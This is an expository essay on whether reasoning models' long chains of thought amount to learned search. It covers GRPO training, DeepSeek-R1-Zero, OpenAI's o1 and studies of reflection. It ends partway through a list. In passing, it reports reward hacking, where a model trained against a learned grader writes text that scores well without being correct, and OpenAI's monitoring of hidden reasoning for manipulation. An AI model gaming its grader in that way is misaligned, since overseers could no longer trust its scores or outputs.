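# Long chain-of-thought in reasoning models: learned search or text that resembles it

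## Reasoning models, and what would count as search

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI released o1 in 2024, and DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 with a detailed account of how it made the model. On a hard mathematics problem, such a model can write thousands of words as it proposes an approach, checks a step, writes "wait", drops the approach and tries another.

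A long chain of thought looks a lot like a search for a solution. Training may have taught the model a procedure for finding answers, which it runs as it writes. Or training may have taught it to write longer text in the style of someone searching, while the answer comes from elsewhere. Researchers disagree about which description fits better, partly because they use the word "search" loosely, so it needs a definition strict enough that a model could fail to meet it.

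### How a language model writes

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. A program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. In *Foundations of Large Language Models*, Xiao and Zhu (2026) write the probability of the next token as $\Pr(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$, where $x$ is the question and $y_{<i}$ is everything the model has written so far. Because the choice is random, the same model can give different answers to the same question. A temperature setting controls how often the program picks a token other than the most likely one.

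In this loop, the model cannot remove a token after generating it. It can write that an earlier step was wrong, but the step stays in the text, and later tokens still depend on it.

Each run of the network also passes through the same number of layers, however hard the question is. A calculation with more steps than the layers can perform has to be spread over many runs, and the text carries intermediate results from one run to the next. Xiao and Zhu give this example: John is twice as old as Mary, and Mary will be 10 in three years; how old is John? A model that answers immediately may give 20, by pairing "twice" with "10". A model that first writes that Mary is 10 − 3 = 7 can then double the 7 to get 14. This intermediate text is called the chain of thought. People first obtained it by adding a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Reasoning models write it without being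 asked, and at far greater length.

### What the training rewards

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, in which a program checks the final answer and the check supplies the training signal. The plainest case on record is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of DeepSeek-R1 that DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained straight from a base model, the pretrained network before anyone has tuned it to reason. (DeepSeek-R1 itself went through further stages, some of which had it imitate example texts.)

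For each question, the current model writes 16 outputs. A program gives each one an accuracy reward, by comparing a number in a box with the known answer or by running code against test cases, and a format reward for keeping the reasoning between two markers. Nobody grades the reasoning. An algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) then turns the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ of the group into an advantage for each output:

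$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 outputs are right and earn 1, the other 12 earn 0, and the format reward is the same for all. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right output gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training adjusts the network's weights to make outputs with positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. If only one output were right, its advantage would be about 3.87, and training would push its probability up more strongly. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. To keep training stable, GRPO clips the effect of any large change in an output's probability and penalizes the model for drifting far from a reference copy.

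This arithmetic requires the base model to succeed sometimes, or there is nothing to reinforce. It also gives the whole output the same advantage, so if a model goes down a dead end, backs out and then solves the problem, the dead end is reinforced as much as the step that solved it. So is a "let me double-check" that changed nothing. Even bad logic can earn full reward if the final answer is correct. Xiao and Zhu imagine a model that gets the right answer to 2x + 4 = 10 by saying that x must be half of 10, which is 5, and that 5 − 2 = 3.

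An outcome reward can strengthen either a real search or text that merely happened to accompany a right answer. DeepSeek-AI reports that checking and exploring alternatives emerged during training without anyone teaching them, but the reward alone does not show whether it strengthened a search or only the accompanying text.

### A search small enough to see whole

Search means generating candidates, evaluating them, and using the evaluations to decide what to try next and what to return. The number game Countdown illustrates each of these steps. The player must reach a target by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing a given set of numbers, using each exactly once. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) used Countdown to teach a small language model to search in text. The example here, from *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* by Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues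 (2025), is to make 16 from 96, 11, 78 and 22.

There are six ways to pick two of the four numbers and four operations to apply to them, so there are 24 possible first moves. Each leaves three numbers and 12 second moves, and each of those leaves two numbers and 4 last moves. That makes 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 complete paths.

The first step, 96 − 78 = 18, gets close to the target of 16 and leaves 11, 22 and 18. Next, 22 − 11 = 11 leaves only 18 and 11. These cannot make 16, because their difference is 7, their sum is 29, their product is 198, and 18 does not divide evenly by 11. Returning to 11, 22 and 18 and trying 22 / 11 = 2 instead leaves 18 and 2, and 18 − 2 = 16.

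The numbers currently available are the *state*. A *move* turns one state into another. *Evaluation* includes comparing 7 and 29 with 16. It also includes the rougher judgment that 18 is a good place to start because it is near the target, which programmers call a heuristic. *Memory* of what has failed keeps the player from trying 22 − 11 again. *Backtracking* is the return to 11, 22 and 18. A *stopping rule* ends the search when the player reaches the target or has no options left.

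Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) give a minimal definition of search in *Measuring AI Reasoning*. A search passes through states $s_1, s_2, \dots$, where each new state is $s_t = f_t(s_{t-1})$, and halts at the first $k$ for which $H(x, s_k) = 1$. The process counts as search because both the choice of the next step $f_t$ and the stopping time $k$ depend on the states it passes through. A procedure that always takes the same five steps is therefore not search, even if it always works, because its intermediate results don't affect which steps it takes or when it stops.

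The same search fits on one line of text:

> Make 16 from 96, 11, 78, 22. 96−78=18, have 11, 22, 18. 22−11=11, have 18, 11. 18−11=7, no. 18+11=29, no. Back to 11, 22, 18. 22/11=2, have 18, 2. 18−2=16, yes.

Gandhi and colleagues call such a line a stream of search. (The solver that Qin and colleagues used tried one more failed path here, 18 − 11 = 7 and 22 − 7 = 15, before the division.) Without the failed attempts, the line contains only the solution: 96 − 78 = 18, 22 / 11 = 2, 18 − 2 = 16.

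The line leaves out part of the search, such as the reason 96 − 78 came first. Gandhi and colleagues designed their format to write out the current state, the goal, the goal checks, the backtracking and the order of exploration. They left the heuristic and the pruning of hopeless branches implicit, for the model to work out internally. A trace, meaning one complete chain of thought for one problem, can therefore come from a real search and still show only part of it. But a model that saw the solution immediately could write the same line, including the failed attempts, because similar lines earned reward in training. A reader could not tell from the wording alone whether the model had searched.

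### A program around the model, or text inside it

People have long put language models inside programs that are explicitly written to search. The simplest method is best-of-N, in which the model writes N separate answers, a verifier scores them, and the program returns the one with the highest score. This is only partly a search, because the program uses the scores to choose what to return but not what to try next. In tree search, the program has the model propose several next steps, scores each, and then extends the better ones or goes back to an earlier step. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (January 2026) applies this approach to reasoning models. It describes a program that halts the model at the end of a step, looks ahead in several possible directions, estimates each one's chance of success and the computation it would take, and picks one.

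Gandhi and colleagues call such methods extrinsic and contrast them with intrinsic search, which the model carries out itself within a single chain. The dispute is only about intrinsic search. No program lists the open branches or prevents repeats, so the model has to do any bookkeeping itself, either in its text or in its activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs). The model is also at a disadvantage because failed branches stay in the text it continues from, whereas a tree-search program can remove them from the model's view.

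### Computing an answer now, or having learned it earlier

A system can produce a good choice without searching for it. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post Beren Millidge wrote at the company Conjecture, distinguishes two kinds of optimizer. A direct optimizer handles each new situation by working out the options, evaluating them and picking the best, as a chess program does when it searches the tree of possible moves. An amortized optimizer has learned from many examples of good solutions how to map situations to answers, and at run time it just applies that mapping. The term comes from accounting, where amortizing a cost means spreading it over time. Here, the heavy computation is done once, in training, and all later uses draw on the result.

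Given more computation, a direct optimizer searches deeper into the tree and can find moves unlike any it has made before, while an amortized optimizer is still limited by how well its training generalizes. According to Millidge, a tree-searching chess program needs little beyond the rules and a lot of computation, while an amortized player would need to train on millions of games.

Real systems mix the two. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, combined a tree search with learned networks that suggested moves and evaluated positions. A person solving the Countdown problem would also use both. A practised player sees that 96 − 78 is close to 16, but has to try out ways of using 11 and 22. Millidge, writing before there were reasoning models, guessed in a footnote that chain-of-thought prompting brings out a very basic direct optimization. The post also pointed out that an optimizer could form across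 many passes of the network, rather than within one, with written tokens carrying information between passes.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on an objective which the system explicitly represents. When training (the base optimizer) produces a network that fits this description, the paper calls the network a mesa-optimizer. The definition concerns internal structure rather than behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Hubinger told the podcast AXRP (2021) that the paper defines optimization "in a very mechanistic way" and that others define it differently. For example, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance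 allows us to describe a system as having goals whenever doing so predicts what it will do.

Why would training ever produce a searcher, when it could produce a large stock of habits? Hubinger and colleagues answer with a toy model. Let $P$ be the total optimization that training can apply, in bits, and $N$ the number of different situations, each needing its own policy. Giving the network the ability to do $x$ bits of search at run time costs training $f(x)$ bits. What is left over gets spread across all the situations, so training should choose

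$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

An extra bit of run-time search is worthwhile as long as it takes fewer than $N$ bits away from training, so more varied tasks favor search. Hubinger and colleagues add that search is easier to implement in a network that can store and reread intermediate results. RLVR on mathematics and code has both features, since it uses a great many distinct problems and the chain of thought can store intermediate results. This is a reason to expect learned search, but it doesn't show that search is learned. Hubinger and colleagues say their model rests on questionable simplifications. They also note that search may be hard to learn because training improves a network in small steps, and half a search algorithm may earn no reward.

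A language model that solves Countdown in writing seems to meet their definition, provided that its written evaluations really affect what it writes next. The combinations of numbers form a search space, and "equals 16" is an objective with two values, yes and no. This requires a loose reading of "internally", because the candidates appear in text, but it seems fair to count the model and the text it writes and rereads as one system. However, the objective comes with the question, so a model could learn a search procedure without learning a goal, which matters for arguments about safety.

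### Three views

On the search view, training taught the model a search procedure which it runs in its chain of thought. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, give the view a precise form. The base model supplies the initial odds of each next step. After a failed attempt the model reflects and marks some step as the mistake, and each such mark lowers the score of that step when the model is next at the same point:

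$$\ell(a \mid x, C, h) = \ell_0(a \mid x, h) - \eta \, n(h, a; C)$$

Here $\ell_0$ is the base model's score for step $a$ after the partial solution $h$, $n$ counts how often the text so far ($C$) has marked that step as wrong, and $\eta$ sets the size of the correction. Each mark multiplies the step's relative odds by $e^{-\eta}$. How much this helps depends on where the marks fall. In Countdown, ruling out a first move eliminates 48 complete paths, while ruling out a second move such as 22 − 11 eliminates 4. Wolf and colleagues prove that when the model can spot only late mistakes, retrying within one chain has no asymptotic advantage over drawing fresh answers. Their formula makes the search view specific enough that it could be shown false for a given model.

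On the elicitation view, the base model could already do these things, and training made it do them more often or at better moments. Xiao and Zhu lean this way when they describe reasoning as a latent ability from pretraining that prompts or reinforcement learning must activate. Qin and colleagues trained tiny networks from scratch on Countdown and then applied GRPO. The network that had learned from full search traces moved away from the strategy in those traces and solved more puzzles than the solver that produced them, which looks like new search. The network that had learned from bare solutions got much better at its first try, but the puzzles it now solved at once were ones it could solve within 64 tries before GRPO, which looks like elicitation.

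On the surface view, much of the search-like text does not help find the answer. Xiao and Zhu also acknowledge that the network's hidden layers may settle the answer within the first few tokens, and that the pages of derivation may follow from it. They note that a nonsensical chain can also precede a correct answer.

The three views are competing accounts of reasoning models in general, but each can be true of a different part of the same trace. A model might start with 96 − 78 because the base model also tended to, then actually test 22 − 11 and use the failure to choose its next step, and then, after reaching 16, check 18 − 2 three times to no effect. It is therefore more useful to ask how much of the text each view describes, and on which problems, than to ask which view is true.

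### Four tests

Correct answers don't show whether a reasoning model is searching. Nwadike and colleagues point out that a model that has seen three problems of some type may have to reason through the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 can solve the next from familiarity, and both can get the same score. We therefore need other evidence, which we can sort using four tests.

The *structure* test is whether the trace explores without needless repetition. In a Countdown trace, returning to 22 − 11 after ruling it out shows that the memory of earlier attempts has been lost. Announcing a new approach and then repeating the old one does not really generate a new candidate. This test needs only the text, which makes it simple to run but also the easiest to pass by imitation.

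*Use* means that the results in the trace affect the answer. An experimenter can test this by changing the line above to read 22/11=3 and letting the model continue. If the model goes on to 18 − 3 = 15 and keeps looking, it was using the written result. If it still gives 16, the answer came from somewhere else. The test is imperfect because a capable model may notice the planted error and correct it without saying so, which is also a kind of use.

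*Origin* is the question of whether training added the behaviour. The natural test is to compare the trained model with the base model over many attempts, usually by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If the base model reaches the same solutions given enough samples, elicitation is the simpler explanation. This test distinguishes the search view from the elicitation view but provides little evidence about the surface view, because a search procedure that the base model learned from human text and RLVR only elicited would still be a search procedure.

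*Scaling* is the test of whether writing more text improves accuracy in the way search predicts, including on larger problems. Adding a fifth number to a Countdown problem raises the number of paths from 1,152 to 46,080, and Gandhi and colleagues found that written searches at that size can run to 60,000 tokens. A model that searches should write more as the tree grows, and its accuracy should improve when it is allowed to. A model that relies on habit should do well on problems of familiar size and fail on larger ones, however much it writes. But a rise in accuracy with length is weak evidence of search by itself, because extra tokens can help a network compute even if they don't record a search. Xiao and Zhu describe experiments in which meaningless "pause" tokens gave a network extra room to compute before it answered. The test should therefore compare one long chain with many short independent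 ones that use the same total compute.

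## What developers and later studies saw during training

If training teaches a model to search, developers should be able to see this happen by saving copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and comparing what each one writes. OpenAI published almost none of this evidence for o1, so outsiders spent months arguing about what the company had built. DeepSeek then published a good deal of it for R1-Zero. Others have since trained smaller models in a similar way to find out whether it helps when a model revises its reasoning partway through.

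### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI announced o1 on September 12, 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) credits the model's abilities to reinforcement learning on its own chain of thought. According to the company, o1 learns to notice and correct its mistakes, to break hard steps into simpler ones, and "to try a different approach when the current one isn't working". On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one answer each, while OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-4o, solved 12%.

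The description matches the definition of search fairly well, since it includes both evaluation and backtracking. But OpenAI's announcement gave no measurements, such as how often o1 corrected itself early and late in training, or how answers with a correction compared with those without. OpenAI also did not disclose the training problems, the algorithm, or whether anything graded the intermediate steps. It did publish a few complete traces. In one, o1 works on a cipher by trying one reading after another, introducing many with "Alternatively".

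Users could not collect more traces because OpenAI showed them only a model-written summary of the reasoning. OpenAI wanted to monitor the chain of thought for signs of problems such as manipulation. This meant it could not train the chain to be polite or compliant, and it did not want to show users such a chain. It also cited competitive advantage. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that OpenAI did not want rivals to train their models on its reasoning, and he objected to the policy.

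Some of the announced results made the question even harder to answer, because a program outside the model chose among many of its answers. The AIME score rose to 83% when the program took the most common of 64 answers, and to 93% when it used a learned scoring function to rank 1,000 answers. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, OpenAI trained a special version of o1, sampled many candidate solutions for each problem and submitted 50. It chose the 50 partly by running the candidates on test cases, some of which the model had written. These submissions earned 213 points, compared with an average of 156 for submissions picked at random.

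### The argument over where the search was

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who writes the newsletter Interconnects, made an early and detailed guess at how o1 worked. Lambert's post *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1* describes a system that searches while it answers. For each step of reasoning, the model would write several candidates and rate them before going on. Lambert pointed to o1's high price, which suggested hidden computation behind each visible step, and to OpenAI's chart of accuracy against computation, which suggested that the amount of search could be adjusted. In the published traces, o1 also went back over its earlier reasoning and judged it. Lambert doubted that an ordinary language model could do that alone, since such models tended to stick to an error once they had made it. OpenAI staff had told developers that o1 was a "model" and "not a system",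 so Lambert supposed that a single network both wrote the steps and scored them.

Sasha Rush, a computer science professor, set out the possibilities more systematically in a lecture, as a list of four suspects:

- *Guess and check.* The model writes many attempts, a verifier finds the ones that succeed, and training reinforces those.
- *Process rewards.* A second model scores each step, so that training can tell a good step from a bad one within the same attempt.
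- *Search as in AlphaZero*, DeepMind's game-playing program. A tree search finds good lines of reasoning, and the model trains on what the search found.
- *Learning to correct.* The model trains on chains that contain a mistake and its repair.

These recipes could all produce a model that writes "wait" and changes course, but the word would mean something different in each case. A reader of Interconnects suggested a way to carry out the last recipe by taking a worse and a better answer to the same question and writing a chain that pivots from the worse to the better. A model trained to imitate such chains would produce convincing corrections whether or not it could tell that its first answer was wrong.

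By December 2024 Lambert was arguing the opposite. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* rejects search at run time and process rewards as explanations of o1, but keeps guess and check and learning to correct. It argues that o1 writes one long chain, which reinforcement learning on checkable answers (RLVR) has made good. OpenAI could have drawn its chart of accuracy against test-time compute by sorting ordinary answers by length, so the chart doesn't imply a setting that controls compute. Branching would also be awkward to build, because it is unclear how a language model could reliably write one step at a time while something else verified each branch. Lambert had also seen a hint of the behaviour himself. When the team behind Tulu 3, an open model, ran its RLVR training for longer than was useful, the model began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that" several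 times in one chain.

In this second account, Lambert still assumed that OpenAI uses language models to find where a failed chain went wrong and to supply a next step from which o1 can try again. The only search he counted was the trial and error of reinforcement learning during training. But according to the search view, if that trial and error teaches a model to explore well within one chain, the finished model is also searching implicitly. Nobody could test that view in the argument about o1, because everyone was reasoning from a handful of traces that OpenAI had picked.

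### DeepSeek's record of R1-Zero

In January 2025, DeepSeek showed that a model can reach results close to o1's without tree search, process rewards or examples of corrected reasoning. Its R1-Zero model used none of them. The template in *DeepSeek-R1* asks for a reasoning process and then an answer, and DeepSeek deliberately left out any instruction to reflect or to use a particular strategy. R1, however, imitated example texts, some of which DeepSeek got by prompting models for answers with reflection and verification. R1-Zero is therefore a cleaner case for studying whether reflection develops during training.

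DeepSeek had tried two more elaborate methods, process rewards and tree search, and reported why it gave them up. Process rewards required defining what counts as one step in general reasoning and judging whether each step was right, and both were hard. A model trained against a learned grader is also prone to reward hacking, where it finds text that scores well without being correct. Tree search was difficult because text has far more possible continuations than a chess position. DeepSeek capped the number of continuations at each point, but the model could then get stuck on mediocre solutions. One team's failures don't show that OpenAI had done without such methods.

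The plain recipe raised R1-Zero's average score on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 71.0% according to the first version of the report, and to 77.9% according to the revised one, which followed the paper's publication in *Nature* in September 2025. Over the same training, its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. DeepSeek also tracked accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems graded from 1 to 5 in difficulty. Accuracy on levels 1 to 3 soon reached 90–95% and stayed there, while accuracy on level 5 rose from about 55% to 90%. This fits the view that the model learned to search, since search should help most on hard problems, but the easy problems had little room left for improvement whatever the method.

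DeepSeek first described the growth in response length as a development within the model, not the result of outside adjustment. But according to the revised report, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped.

DeepSeek's most direct evidence of reflection is a count of ten words that three experts chose as reflective: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The count rose five- to sevenfold over training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek concludes that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages. But the spike came at about the time the length limit doubled, and a model with more room may simply write more of everything. The list also includes "but" and "however", which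 any long piece of mathematical prose will contain. If the count is per response rather than per thousand words, longer responses alone could account for much of the rise.

Then there is the passage that made R1-Zero famous. An intermediate version of the model had to find the sum of the real solutions of

$$\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x, \qquad a > 1.$$

The model squared both sides, isolated the inner root, squared again and arrived at $x^4 - 2ax^2 - x + (a^2 - a) = 0$. Some lines later it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and then wrote that it would re-evaluate the problem step by step. DeepSeek presents this as the model learning to give a problem more thought by reconsidering its first approach.

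After the announcement, the model returns to the original equation, squares both sides, isolates the inner root and proposes to square again, as it did the first time. The printed excerpt stops there, before any answer. The model could have tried a new idea by factoring the fourth-degree polynomial into $(x^2 + x + 1 - a)(x^2 - x - a)$. Only one root, $x = (\sqrt{4a-3} - 1)/2$, satisfies the original equation. The model may have found this later, or found an error by repeating its steps. But on the structure test, the printed passage is weak evidence, because the model announces a fresh start and then repeats the old steps.

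OpenAI's 2025 paper on competitive programming gives a better example. When a solution is hard to verify, o3, the successor to o1, writes a second program that solves the problem by brute force. This program is too slow to submit but simple enough to trust, so o3 compares its outputs with those of the fast program. The model's wording cannot change whether the outputs match. For the 2024 olympiad, OpenAI's engineers had built a procedure to test and select an earlier model's programs, but o3 devised its own check and reached a gold-medal score without that procedure. OpenAI illustrates the behaviour with an example but does not report how often the check caught an error.

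### Reflection before reinforcement learning

Reflection emerged in training only if it was absent from the base model, and DeepSeek's own account of that model gives reason to doubt that it was absent. The base model learned from web pages and e-books. DeepSeek did not deliberately add machine-written text, but some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The data also included a great deal of mathematics and code and therefore, according to DeepSeek, a significant volume of reasoning traces. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that this exposure lets the base model generate plausible candidate solutions, and that reinforcement learning can then identify and strengthen the good ones. This is close to the elicitation view, even though DeepSeek's model is the best-known example of emergence.

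In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Zichen Liu and colleagues found self-reflection in the text of base models, including DeepSeek's, before any reinforcement learning. On the origin test, then, reinforcement learning did not create the habit of writing "wait, let me check", though it may have changed when the model does it, or how well.

Liu and colleagues also found a reason to doubt that longer outputs reflect deeper thought. Common implementations of GRPO divide each output's contribution by its number of tokens. In the earlier example with 4 right answers out of 16, a wrong output has an advantage of −0.58, so each token receives a push of −0.00058 if the output is 1,000 tokens long, and a tenth of that if it is 10,000 tokens long. Because training discourages each token less in long wrong answers than in short ones, wrong answers tend to get longer. Among right answers,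 training favors short ones, because each of their tokens gets a stronger push.

Rising response length can therefore partly reflect a bias from dividing by length in the training objective. How much of R1-Zero's growth this explains is unclear, because DeepSeek's published objective compares whole outputs and shows no division by length. Still, growth in length can't count as evidence of search until someone has ruled out this bias.

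### Whether a change of approach helps

DeepSeek showed that reflective words became more common as accuracy rose, but not that the chains containing them were the correct ones. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested this on more than a million traces.

The researchers trained three models with GRPO. They trained the smallest, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights), separately on cryptic crossword clues, mathematics problems and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of the way on a crowded grid. They trained the two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, on mathematics only. Every 50 steps, they had the current checkpoint answer a fixed set of test problems eight times at each of four temperatures. For the small model on mathematics, that comes to 320,000 traces (500 problems × 20 checkpoints × 4 temperatures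 × 8 answers).

A trace counted as a *shift* only if it contained a phrase such as "wait", "scratch that" or "this fails because", and GPT-4o, acting as judge, found that the model had changed its plan by rejecting an earlier idea, switching method or resolving a contradiction. Doubtful cases counted as no shift. GPT-4o matched the majority human label on 18 of 20 traces, although the human labellers agreed with one another only moderately.

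Shifts turned up in about 6.3% of all traces. They did not become more frequent as training went on, and they usually came with lower accuracy:

| Model and task | Accuracy before → after training | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 7.7% → 10.0% | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 31.0% → 35.0% | 2.7% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
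| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 0.00% → 0.01% | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 61.6% → 66.4% | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 40.2% → 48.4% | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |

The small model's pooled accuracy across all three tasks, 2.6% with a shift and 16.4% without, is misleading because more than four fifths of the shifted traces are Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solves with or without a shift. Comparing only the mathematics traces is fairer, though some of that gap arises because models change course more often on problems that are too hard for them. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared traces for the same problem, the small model's deficit in mathematics after a shift shrank from 18 percentage points to about 8. Its apparent advantage on crosswords after a shift shrank from about 11 points to 3, which is too small to distinguish from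 chance.

The remaining deficit does not prove that shifts do harm. A model may write "wait" mainly in attempts that have already gone wrong, in which case shifted traces would score badly even if every shift improved the odds of a correct answer. But spontaneous changes of approach are too rare, and too often end in a wrong answer, to account for much of these models' success.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also looked for "aha moments" in a stricter sense. A checkpoint had one on a given problem if every earlier checkpoint had nearly always failed the problem and rarely shifted on it, and if traces with a shift now did better than the checkpoint's average. In mathematics, with thresholds chosen by a search over several settings, fewer than 1% of the combinations of problem and checkpoint qualified.

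It is unclear how far this carries over to R1-Zero. The runs lasted 1,000 steps at most, and 500 for the larger models, whereas "wait" was still rare in R1-Zero at step 4,000. A step is not the same amount of training in both cases, but the small gains in the table suggest that these models had not learned much. All three had also been instruction-tuned before the runs, so they were not base models. The prompts also encouraged the models to reconsider. The crossword prompt supplied a sentence beginning with "Wait" to use when a check failed, so some of the shifts may come from the prompt.

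The length limit may matter most. The mathematics prompt allowed 750 tokens, while the correct mathematical chains that DeepSeek collected from an intermediate version of R1 averaged about 6,100. A model that switches approach halfway through 750 tokens may not have room to finish the new one, which alone would make it do worse after a shift.

The researchers also tested R1 and GPT-4o. In their detailed results, about 5% of R1's mathematics traces contain a shift, and 20% of those reach the right answer, compared with 54% of the rest. Elsewhere the paper reports a shift rate of no more than 0.25% for R1, which is hard to reconcile with this. R1 also solved only about half of the MATH-500 problems in these runs, while DeepSeek reports 97.3% on the same test. Something in the set-up, perhaps the length limit or the strict matching of answers, kept the model from working as it normally does.

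In a last experiment, the researchers triggered the change of approach themselves. After the model had answered, they queried it again with the added line "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." The small model's accuracy on mathematics rose by 8.41 points, from 32.2% to 40.6%. About 50,600 wrong answers became right and 23,500 right answers became wrong. The abstract ties such gains to moments of high uncertainty, but the 8.41-point gain was measured across all answers, including confident ones.

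How much the cue helped depended on the model's uncertainty. The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy, $H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v) \log p_t(v)$, where $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. In a follow-up with three differently worded cues, an answer whose average entropy was one standard deviation higher had 2.2 to 2.5 times the odds of being right after the cue, for the same problem and the same first result. Spontaneous shifts showed no such pattern. In mathematics, they were less common in uncertain traces and did not reliably help in those traces either.

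This is hard to explain on a pure surface view, since adding a line of text that prompts reconsideration changed many answers, mostly for the better. It suggests that the small Qwen model could improve on its first attempt but rarely tried to at a useful moment. On the elicitation view, longer training should fix this. The effect depends on the model, though. The larger Qwen model gained 6 points on the subset tested, and Llama lost 4. All three wordings in the follow-up also included a statement that the model's reasoning might be wrong. A neutral prompt to continue would have shown how much of the gain came from reconsidering and how much from making another attempt.

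## What theory says about searching in left-to-right text

In the training records, reflective words, response length and accuracy all rose together, so it is hard to tell which caused the others. Theorists avoid this problem by replacing the language model with something simple enough to prove theorems about, such as a random walk on a graph. Their conclusions are exact for the simplified problem but apply to a real reasoning model only to the extent that the simplifications hold for it.

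### What extra tokens make possible

In each layer of a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, all positions in the text gather information from earlier positions simultaneously. Longer text adds more parallel work but no more layers, so one pass through the layers can test many Countdown moves at once but cannot make a long series of choices that each depend on the result of the previous one.

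Complexity theorists describe this limit with TC⁰, the class of problems that constant-depth circuits can solve if their gates can count. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰. Most theorists believe TC⁰ excludes many easy serial tasks, such as working out where five cups end up after a long series of swaps.

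Writing out intermediate results raises the limit on sequential computation. A network with 60 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can apply up to 60,000 layers in sequence. The usual proof has the transformer imitate a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records the machine's current state and what it has just written, and the network's next pass uses that record to compute the machine's next step.

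Merrill and Sabharwal proved how far this goes in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). In the notation of *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026), CoT(r(n)) is the class of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can decide by writing on the order of r(n) tokens for an input of length n. TIME(r(n)) is the class that a Turing machine can decide in that many steps. Then

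$$\mathrm{TIME}(r(n)) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(r(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}(r(n)^2 + n^2)$$

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. By the left-hand inclusion, if a Turing machine can finish a search in r steps, some transformer can write it out in about r tokens. The right-hand inclusion is a ceiling, because r tokens can never do more than roughly r² + n² steps of ordinary computation. A chain whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input adds little power.

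So a transformer can carry out a search in a long chain, but Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their constructions do not imply that transformers can learn to use the steps. In their proof, they set the weights by hand and let the precision of the network's arithmetic grow with the length of the text. The resulting chain is a log of a machine's tape and looks nothing like the text of a model that writes "wait" in the middle of some algebra.

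*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that training a simplified one-layer transformer with rewards only for the final answer can teach it to traverse a graph, a task it cannot do without intermediate steps. The model learns a general procedure that moves through the graph one vertex at a time, provided that enough of the training problems are short. Without the short problems, learning becomes infeasible. Because the task has a simple iterative solution, the result shows that outcome rewards can teach serial computation, but not that they can teach a model to reject one candidate and try another.

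### Finding the rare steps

*Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2025) models reasoning as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each state is a statement, such as an equation. Easy steps, such as rearranging terms, connect statements into dense clusters. Hard steps, such as applying the right theorem, are rare links from one cluster to another. The language model is given a starting statement and a final one, and has to get from the first to the second.

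Suppose there are K clusters of about M statements each, and that the model takes a hard step with probability of about ε when it is at a statement that has one. It spends roughly 1/M of its time at such statements, so it needs about M/ε steps to leave a cluster. It has to do this about K times, which gives an expected total of

$$\frac{KM}{\varepsilon}$$

up to logarithmic factors. With 10 clusters of 100 statements and ε at one in a million, that is around a billion steps, nearly all of them spent rearranging terms. Making hard steps ten times as likely would cut the total by a factor of ten.

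Boosting every unlikely step would not work, because many unlikely steps stay inside a cluster and lead nowhere new. The model first has to find out which ones leave. Kim and colleagues use a simple search for this:

1. Pick a random statement and start several random walks from it.
2. Let the walks run long enough to cover the cluster, and record every statement they visit.
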